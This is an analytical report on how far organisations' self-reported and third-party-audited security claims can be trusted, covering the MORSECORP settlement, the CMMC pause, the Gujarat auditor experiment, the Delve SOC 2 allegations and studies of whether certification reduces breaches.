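MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a wrong score on file for more than two years. It admitted the main facts in a settlement, described in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

- **January 2018 to January 2021.** The company had no consolidated written security plan for each of the systems that its contracts covered. It also used an outside company to host its email, without making sure that the host met the required security standard, and continued to do so until September 2022.
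- **January 2021.** It reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department.
- **July 2022.** A cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142.
- **January 2023.** Its head of security filed a whistleblower lawsuit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.
- **March 2023.** The government served the company with a subpoena about its security practices.
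- **June 2023.** The company corrected its score, eleven months after the consultant's warning.
- **March 2025.** The Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million.

A score of 104 means that the company claimed to have lost six points from the maximum of 110. A score of −142 means that it had lost 252. A contractor that failed all 42 five-point requirements would lose 210 points, and losing the other 42 would take at least 14 more failures, so at least 56 of the 110 requirements were unmet. The company admitted that the lack of some of these controls could lead to significant exploitation of its network or the removal of defence information.

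The head of security brought the case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30% according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the plaintiff. The head of security's share was $851,000, or 18.5%.

The admitted facts do not establish whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The company's knowledge after July 2022 is much clearer, because it then had the consultant's lower score and left 104 in the government's database. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor failing to promptly update its self-assessed score after a lower outside assessment.

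The Defense Department could not have detected any of this from the score. Its database would have shown 104 both for a careful contractor six points short of the maximum and for one that had failed more than half the requirements. The correction depended on an outside assessor, an employee willing to sue and a subpoena.

### Outside assessment under CMMC

In 2019, the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from "self-attestation", according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The programme's main purpose was to check whether contractors met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones for most of them.

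GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three CMMC levels, which depend on how sensitive the contractor's information is. The Department of War planned to introduce them in phases over three years. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments, and outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. On 13 July 2026, according to its *About CMMC*, the department suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the whole programme.

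| Level | Original design | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | Yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements | In force |
| 2: controlled unclassified information | Assessment against all 110 requirements every three years, by an accredited outside organisation if the information is defence-related and otherwise by the contractor | Self-assessment only |
| 3: the most critical of that information | Department assessors also check 24 further requirements | Not required during the pause |

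Level 2 contractors must still confirm every year that they meet the requirements. They can post a conditional result with a score of 88 and have 180 days to finish the remaining items. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that outside assessors are still working during the pause, so contractors can choose to be assessed even though the department does not require it.

The threshold of 88 gives contractors more reason to inflate their scores. When scores were only recorded in a database, a contractor with 80 points had little reason to round up. Now eight points can decide whether it is eligible for a contract, and it calculates its own score. The average of 51 in CyberSheath's 2026 survey suggests that many contractors are still below the threshold.

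The main argument for the pause is cost. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, and small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry. GAO also warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of outside assessors. Issuing many waivers to get around the shortage could defeat the purpose of the programme.

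Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Davies criticised "point-in-time" assessments and wanted continuous ones. This is a fair criticism of a check that happens once every three years. But the pause has removed that check and left in force self-assessments that happen just as rarely and that nobody outside the company tests.

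According to Davies, more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause. This is unsurprising because the department had asked the companies that would pay for the assessments, and its stated aim was to reduce their costs. The outside assessors, who have their own commercial interest, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that the department still has to resolve this. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposes loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026).

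By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In the meantime, the Department of Defense is relying on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". Under the rule in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, if the department's own assessors find that a contractor does not meet the requirements, their result overrides the one on record.

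Outside assessments offer a small test of how well contractors judge their own readiness. In CyberSheath's survey, 63% of the contractors that had undergone one said they passed at the first attempt, MeriTalk reports. Nearly all had paid for help to prepare, and few companies would book an assessment they expected to fail, so more than a third apparently misjudged their readiness. Outside assessors can also pass a company that should fail, and that risk depends partly on who pays and supervises them.

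### An insurer's question about multifactor authentication

Insurers also use questionnaires, and they may look closely at the answers when a customer makes a claim. In 2022, the US insurer Travelers went to court over a policy it had issued to International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer's application had included a signed statement about its use of multifactor authentication. Soon after the policy began, the manufacturer suffered a ransomware attack and made a claim.

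After investigating, Travelers alleged that the company used multifactor authentication to protect only its firewall, the device that filters traffic between its network and the internet, and not its servers or other systems. The insurer argued that it would not have issued the policy had it known, and asked a federal court to rescind it, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. The company agreed to rescission later that summer, so the court did not decide whether the statement was false or why someone had signed it.

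If Travelers was right, the company's "yes" was only partly true, because it used multifactor authentication in just one place. Under the Defense Department's scoring, an assessor would have asked which users it covered and deducted three or five points depending on the answer. On an insurance form, a company that says it uses multifactor authentication everywhere the insurer asked about, but doesn't, can end up with no cover at all.

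Rescission can also harm people who never saw the form. If the payroll company's insurer rescinded its policy after an attack, the company would have less money to compensate the hospital and its staff. A hospital that asks suppliers for proof of insurance should therefore also ask what they told the insurer, and check that it matches what they told the hospital.

### How far legal liability makes answers truthful

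Liability works best on people who know that an answer is false. A contractor considering inflating its score weighs the profit from a contract against the risk of getting caught. If a false score would earn it $200,000 in profit and getting caught would cost $4.6 million, as it did for MORSECORP, inflating the score loses money on average when the chance of getting caught is more than about 4.3% (200,000 ÷ 4,600,000).

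The actual chance is unknown but may well be lower. The Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in October 2021, and MORSECORP's was the ninth settlement, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest were $11 million each. About 200,000 companies work for the Defense Department alone, but many hold no sensitive information and most of the rest may be honest, so these figures don't give a detection rate. Still, nine settlements in three and a half years is few for an industry in which assessors found errors of more than 100 points.

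Whistleblowers make false self-reported scores more likely to be caught. A contractor's security manager knows things that a customer can't see, and the False Claims Act gives that manager a financial reason to report them. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, so even a small contractor could owe a large sum. Random government assessments would make detection more likely still, even if they covered only some contractors.

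Penalties for false answers prevent honest mistakes only if they make people check. Someone who wrongly believes that the IT department closes every departing employee's account will otherwise still answer "yes". The False Claims Act encourages checking to some extent, because it covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge. Insurance law can be stricter. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind a policy over a false statement that was important to its decision, even if the customer didn't intend to deceive.

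Liability can also discourage companies from checking their own scores. Before July 2022, MORSECORP might have argued that it believed its score, but it could not argue this after the consultant's report. The right response to such a case is to correct the score at once, but a lawyer could instead conclude that it is safer not to hire a consultant. A legal duty to have an outside assessment would remove the option of not checking, and the suspended phase of CMMC would have imposed that duty on many contractors.

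Liability may explain why the contractors in CyberSheath's surveys became less confident. CMMC now requires a company to affirm its compliance every year, and people tend to read a statement more carefully when they have to stand behind it. Publicity around the MORSECORP case or a better understanding of the requirements could also explain the fall. But the average score rose in the same year, so the doubts did not lead contractors as a group to report lower scores.

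The hospital has fewer legal tools than the government. The False Claims Act generally protects public money, so a private customer that receives a false answer has to rely on its contract or on the ordinary law of misrepresentation. It will often learn that the answer was false only after a breach, and the contract may limit how much it can recover. Its best protection is to make false answers easier to discover before anything goes wrong. For example, it could require the payroll company to disclose any outside assessment that contradicts an answer, and to correct that answer within 30 days.

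## Who pays and supervises the assessors

An outside assessment can expose a false questionnaire answer only if the assessor is willing to report unfavorable findings. The payroll company usually chooses and pays the accountant or certifier that assesses it. The hospital relies on the result but has no say in who does the work and sees very little of it.

An assessor who reports that the company leaves former employees' accounts open may lose its business to a more lenient competitor. Skipping the test saves time, and the company is unlikely to complain. If a former clerk later uses an open account to copy the payroll file, the hospital and its staff bear much of the harm. Assessors do have reasons to be honest, including their licences and reputations. But a good reputation brings in business only if buyers can recognise careful work, and a clean report looks much the same whether or not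 the assessor ran the test.

### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends mostly on the false-pass rate, the share of unsound firms that pass. Suppose 60 of every 100 payroll companies have sound controls, and 57 of those 60 (95%) pass their assessment. If 28 of the 40 unsound companies (70%) also pass, then 57 of the 85 companies that pass are sound, or about 67%. The hospital would have put the chance at 60% without the assessment, so it learns very little from a pass.

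If only 20% of the unsound companies pass, there are 8 false passes and 65 passes in all, and the hospital's confidence rises to 57/65, or about 88%. In general, if *s* is the share of sound firms, *t* the share of sound firms that pass and *f* the false-pass rate:

confidence after a pass = *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

| False-pass rate | Unsound firms that pass, out of 40 | Confidence after a pass |
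|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 | 60% |
| 70% | 28 | 67% |
| 20% | 8 | 88% |
| 5% | 2 | 97% |

In the top row, sound and unsound firms are equally likely to pass, so a pass doesn't help tell them apart. If all 60 sound firms passed and the false-pass rate stayed at 70%, confidence that a passing firm is sound would rise only from 67% to 68%.

No SOC 2 report or certificate shows how often its assessor passes firms that should fail. An assessor who passes nearly everyone might have unusually careful clients or low standards, and someone would have to recheck the same firms to find out which.

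### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

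The auditors already worked under fairly strict rules. The regulator recertified them every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify them for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

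The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
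- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

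The old system produced false readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

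Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The first two rows of the table come from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined. The last two are calculated from those estimates, assuming the back-checks were right.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
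| Lowest possible false-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Highest possible chance that a passing reading was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are limits because auditors may also have reported some clean readings as violations, and each such error would hide one false pass. Even so, a pass under the old system was about as uninformative as in the example with a 70% false-pass rate.

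Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms volunteering for the experiment. These auditors became much more accurate once accuracy was in their financial interest. This counts against the theory, which Duflo and colleagues trace to earlier research on accountants, that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial.

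### Whether better reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on several extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

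The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them probably stayed above the limit. This is probably because an honest report changed a plant's behaviour mainly where it was likely to lead to a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator warned of closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

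The experiment tested all the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay may have helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year, but no comparison group had the other reforms without it. Auditors who had recently had their work back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately.

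The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Supply-chain auditors

Research on factory audits also suggests that who pays affects what auditors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

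The study was observational, so the factories in each group may have differed. For example, buyers might be more willing to pay for audits of factories where they expect problems, which would produce the same pattern even if every auditor were honest. The result for repeat visits raises a concern for security assessments, because a company can keep the same accountant for years. A returning accountant understands the systems better but may also be too comfortable with the client.

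### How far this applies to security

The Gujarat figures are not an estimate of the false-pass rate for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Plants in Gujarat could reportedly buy an audit report for $200 to $300, in a market where almost everyone involved agreed that the results were unreliable. Nobody seems to have repeated a random sample of security audits to see how many give the same result.

Pollution is also easier to judge than security, because a laboratory measures a concentration and compares it with a legal limit. Security assessors, like the people who now audit AI developers, often have to decide whether something is good enough. Two honest assessors may disagree about whether a company's plan for containing incidents is adequate, so a different second opinion doesn't prove that anyone lied.

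Some security controls are easier to recheck than pollution. A back-check on water pollution tests slightly different water from what the first auditor sampled. If a company has kept its records, a second accountant can look up the same 25 former employees months later and should get the same answer. Rechecking won't catch forged records, because both accountants would see the same forgeries.

A bigger difference is that the Gujarat regulator received the audits and could shut a plant down, whereas a SOC 2 report goes to customers, who can complain or leave. Many of them may not read past the auditor's opinion. More honest reports would improve security only if customers acted on them.

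Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. They suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as with company accounts. They still think the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. In all such markets that they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor.

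### The Delve allegations

Delve is a US startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar assessments. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its customers alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms then signed without doing independent tests (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

DeepDelver describes a process that consisted largely of clicking "accept". Customers allegedly received ready-made policies, a standard list of ten risks and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. They could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. When DeepDelver's colleagues worried that this would fail an audit, Delve allegedly reassured them that it had never failed one, but an assessor who passed everyone would produce the same record.

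The customers were partly responsible, if the account is accurate. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew to be untrue because it didn't have time to rewrite them. The company had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. A quick pass benefited everyone in the transaction, but not the people who would later rely on the report.

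Much of the public evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet that led to hundreds of clients' reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a text analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were allegedly identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

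Identical wording in different companies' reports doesn't by itself show misconduct, because accountants' opinions follow a standard form and an honest firm could copy a typing error from its own template into every report. Identical descriptions of different companies' systems would be harder to explain. The most serious allegation is that someone wrote the conclusions before the testing period had ended. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could settle that, unlike the finished reports.

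Delve denies the allegations. It told customers and the press that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that its supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. He blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data.

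Kaushik also apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. The company removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits, and stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work. These steps are consistent with Delve having discovered real problems, but it might also have taken them only to calm its customers.

DeepDelver said that two firms, Accorp and Gradient, audited more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. According to Development Corporate, Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, has parted ways with it (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*). Neither fact shows whether the reports were false. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, noted in May that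 the allegations were unproven, and no court or professional body appears to have ruled on them since.

### How the AICPA responded

The AICPA's concerns about SOC 2 predate DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published the warning about "fast and easy" reports. In April, the magazine's *SOC engagements* advised accountants who contract with compliance software vendors to look closely at any term that gives the vendor control over their judgement or their access to evidence, or that makes them financially dependent on the vendor.

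Depending financially on a vendor could be worse than depending on a client. An accountant who fails one payroll company risks losing one fee, but if a software vendor sends the accountant 200 clients a year and advertises that its customers always pass, one bad report could put all 200 fees at risk.

In May, the AICPA told the accountants who carry out peer reviews how to look for the problem. Until then, a reviewer might have read only one of a firm's SOC 2 files. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that one file is often not enough. If a firm seems to finish its examinations unreasonably fast, or shows other signs of risk, the reviewer may select several files from different partners, often about five, and compare them with one another and with files from earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

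Suppose half of a firm's reports are copies of one template. A reviewer who reads only one report can't detect the copying, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the reviewer picks five reports at random, the chance that at least two are copies is about 81%, but it falls to about 26% if only a fifth of the firm's reports are copies. Comparing five reports should therefore catch a firm that routinely copies, but it will often miss one that copies only for clients in a hurry.

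If a reviewer finds that an examination broke professional standards in important ways, they label it "nonconforming". The firm may then receive a poor peer review report and have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting on 1 June. In some cases, an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions under a programme dating from the mid-2010s.

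These changes address the kind of copying alleged in the Delve case, but peer review has limits. An accounting firm normally hires its own peer reviewer, so the reviewer has the same incentive problem as the firm, and reviews happen only once every three years. The reviewer reads the accountant's files but does not go back to the payroll company to check whether former employees can still log in. A firm that varies its wording and keeps tidy files could therefore pass without having tested much.

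Customers can look up each firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran, itself an accounting firm, also suggests asking whether the auditor has any relationship with a software vendor.

### Seals that nobody renewed

A certifier can also fail by not repeating its reviews. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites and apps displayed to reassure visitors, and it promised to recheck every holder each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors could not tell from the seal when TRUSTe had last reviewed a site.

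TRUSTe replied that the problems were isolated. The missed checks were less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*. If that is right, the failure was much milder than inventing results, but visitors still could not tell which seals were out of date. The FTC's complaint was about the missing reviews. It did not address whether websites with the seal were more trustworthy, which the economist Benjamin Edelman studied separately.

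TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). That was less than $200 per missed review, so the payment may have been smaller than the cost of doing the reviews. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, also bans TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. The bad publicity probably hurt the company more than the payment did, because its business depended on being trusted.

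TRUSTe had made a specific promise, which the FTC could check against the company's records. It would have been much harder to show that a certifier had broken a promise to review its members "regularly". The hospital can check what a certifier has promised to do between the first assessment and the certificate's expiry date, then ask the payroll company for the date of the certifier's last visit.

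### Comparing the remedies

Ways to make assessors more reliable differ in who checks the assessor and in whether anyone looks at the assessed company again.

| Remedy | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised authority checks that certifiers are competent and impartial, and can suspend them | The certifier's clients still choose and pay it |
| Peer review | Other accountants inspect a sample of the firm's files | The reviewer doesn't retest the client's controls |
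| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient assessor | Someone needs the authority to assign one, and new assessors take time to learn the systems |
| Pooled payment | The assessor's fee no longer comes from the company it assesses | Customers who don't contribute still benefit |
| Re-performance | A second assessor repeats some of the tests | It costs money and needs access to the company's records |
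| Liability | People who relied on a false report can recover losses | Cases are slow, and many false reports never cause a visible loss |

The Gujarat experiment shows the risk of relying on accreditation alone. The auditors already had to meet technical standards and could lose their licences for false reports, yet most violations went unreported. Accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 27001 go further by accompanying some auditors on visits. But auditors are likely to behave better than usual while they are being observed, whereas the Gujarat auditors didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat.

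Someone has to organise random assignment and pooled payment. A government can assign assessors to its own contractors, and a large insurer or a group of hospitals might be able to do the same for its suppliers. If 200 hospitals that use the same payroll company split the cost of a thorough $50,000 examination, each would pay $250. But a hospital that refused to pay would benefit almost as much, which may be one reason why the supplier usually pays. As a compromise, the supplier could pay a fixed fee into a fund while its customers choose the assessor. The supplier would still bear the cost, but it could no longer reward an assessor for being lenient.

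Some investors have secured large settlements or awards over bad financial audits. Deloitte agreed in March 2026 to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders of the energy company Scana, after six years in court. An arbitration panel awarded about $9 million to investors who had sued the accounting firm BDO over a collapsed hedge fund, but the case was still under appeal in April. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) describes such suits as typically difficult to bring. A hospital would probably find it even harder to sue over a false SOC 2 report, because it isn't the accountant's client and would have to show that the report, and not just the attacker, caused its loss.

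Re-performance is the most direct check because it tests the company again. It can affect an assessor's behaviour without covering every report. If an independent team repeats a random 20% of assessments, an assessor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one of those repeated. This deters assessors only if they expect a penalty when caught, and most security assessors currently face no re-performance programme. HITRUST's staff review every assessor's submission, but that is closer to peer review than to a repeat test.

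The hospital could do a little of this itself if its contract lets it inspect records. It could get a list of last year's leavers from the payroll company's personnel department, pick five at random and ask to see when the company closed each account. If half of the accounts had stayed open too long, the hospital would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one among the five. If only one in ten had, the chance would be 41%. Such a small test can't replace an examination, but the hospital would probably find out if the examination had never taken place.

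## Whether assessed organisations are more secure

A payroll company can pass a careful, honest assessment and still lose the hospital's data. What a pass is worth depends on whether companies that pass suffer fewer incidents than companies that don't. Researchers have approached this through three different questions:

- Do the controls reduce incidents?
- Does an assessment make companies adopt controls they would otherwise lack?
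- Are companies with a certificate safer than companies without one, whatever the reason?

If only careful companies applied for a certificate, certified suppliers would be safer than others even if the assessment changed nothing. The certificate would still help a hospital choose a supplier, but a government considering making certificates compulsory needs to know whether assessment changes what companies do.

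### Whether controls reduce incidents

Simple comparisons tend to make security look useless or even harmful. Campus Safety Magazine's *Study* (2018) describes University of Notre Dame research on 938 data breaches, which found that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches. This comparison could hide a real benefit, either because hospitals often buy protection after an attack or because those with the most to steal attract more attackers and spend more on defence.

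In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to respond, and 81% did. The survey asked which of 20 controls each firm used and whether it had handled an attack in the past 12 months. Firms with more controls reported more attacks, as in the hospital research.

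The researchers therefore looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that led some firms to adopt more controls but had no other connection with attacks. A lottery for free security software would be ideal, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. The researchers used government guidance from June 2017, about two years before the earliest attacks that the survey covered. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, they compared the 384 that said they had fully implemented it with the other 609.

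The calculation has three steps, each adjusted for differences such as size and industry:

1. Firms that fully implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six of the controls that the researchers considered basic: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption.
2. The same firms were about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack.
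3. If the extra controls caused the whole of that difference, having all six reduces the chance of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points.

For large firms that sell online and use cloud services, this means a fall from 80% to 42%. The researchers also did the calculation using the total number of controls. Firms that followed the guidance had 1.24 more of the 20 controls, so each extra control accounts for about 4.7 points.

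The third step is the weak one because the guidance is more than 140 pages long, and a firm that follows it may also train its staff better or respond to warnings faster. Any benefit from those habits would be wrongly attributed to the controls. If the other 14 controls accounted for part of the 38 points, the estimate is also too high for the basic six. Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance affects attacks only through the controls a firm adopts. They also point out that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack, which would make the estimate too low. The survey does not show which error is larger.

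The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The survey counted every attack firms had to handle, including failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm. Firms described their own controls and may have overrated them, as the US defence contractors did. The survey also left out health care and finance. Even so, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison. It makes it likely that basic controls help, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

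Technical tests support the same conclusion. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites two studies by Such and colleagues on the five Cyber Essentials controls. In 2015 they examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019 they examined 20 small and medium-sized companies with 137 flaws between them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these flaws and partly dealt with another 29%. The studies counted flaws rather than break-ins, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw to get in.

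### Whether assessment changes what organisations do

The US government's "meaningful use" programme encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. Hospitals formally declared, or "attested", that they had met the programme's standards. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested to the first stage with similar hospitals that had not, then compared how breaches changed in the two groups. For example, if breaches fell from six to four per 100 hospitals in the first group and from six to five in the second, the estimated effect of attestation would be one fewer breach per 100 hospitals, because breaches also fell by one per 100 among hospitals that had not attested.

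Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by the hospitals' own staff rose at first and later fell. They found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

The early rise in accidents may have come from the new record systems rather than the attestation. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, found that adopting electronic records roughly tripled a hospital's risk of a breach, mostly through accidents. Pursuing meaningful use, as opposed to attesting to it, had no significant effect on the total number of breaches but multiplied the risk of accidental ones by about 1.8. Because the programme required hospitals both to digitise their records and to protect them, it is a poor test of the protection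 alone. Hospitals that looked harder for breaches may also have found and reported more of them.

Some hospitals may have attested without doing the required security work. *Kansas hospital pays $250K to settle charges* (Dissent, 2019) reports that a 25-bed hospital settled allegations that it had falsely attested to carrying out the required security assessment. If such cases were common, the research would understate the benefit of doing the work, but it would still be a fair test of the programme as it operated.

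To evaluate Cyber Essentials, the UK government has mainly asked organisations what they think. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* looked at how the scheme was running and found that most of the reasons organisations gave for getting certified were about satisfying contracts or customers. The later impact evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate.

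About three-quarters of certificate holders had taken security measures beyond the five controls, and 71% said the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously. But holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate. If they were right, most of their good security was not a result of certification.

Organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their understanding of security as those that held one. DSIT suggests that the non-holders were overconfident, partly because some holders said in interviews that certification had revealed gaps they hadn't known about. This is plausible, but holders could be overconfident too, and the surveys didn't test any organisation's controls.

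The evaluation did not measure attacks, because organisations may have few and may not want to disclose them. The researchers matched the two groups only on size and location. They reached the certified organisations mostly through the companies that had certified them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations they telephoned took part. The surveys are useful evidence of why organisations get certified and what they think of the scheme, but very weak evidence that certification prevents attacks.

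### Where the "92% fewer claims" figure comes from

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. In October 2024, the UK's cyber security minister said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security, because organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim. The same figure appears in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* and IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*.

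In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the figure to the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with the certificate, but does not give the number of organisations or claims behind it. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names AIG as the policy's insurer. The free cover is limited to organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so the figure may not apply to a large payroll company.

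Claims are not the same as incidents. An organisation makes a claim only if it has an incident, knows that it is insured and thinks a claim is worth the trouble. Someone who bought a cyber policy probably remembers it, while someone who got one free with a certificate may not. If certified organisations claim at 8% of the rate of others, then:

0.08 = (relative rate of incidents) × (relative chance of claiming after an incident)

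The table shows what this implies about incidents.

| Certified organisations' chance of claiming after an incident, relative to others | Implied reduction in incidents |
|---|---|
| The same | 92% |
| Half | 84% |
| One-fifth | 60% |
| One-tenth | 20% |

Forgotten policies would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, so certified organisations in this group probably did have fewer incidents, but their certificates may not be the reason. Organisations that get certified may already have been more careful, and those without a certificate may have bought insurance because they expected incidents.

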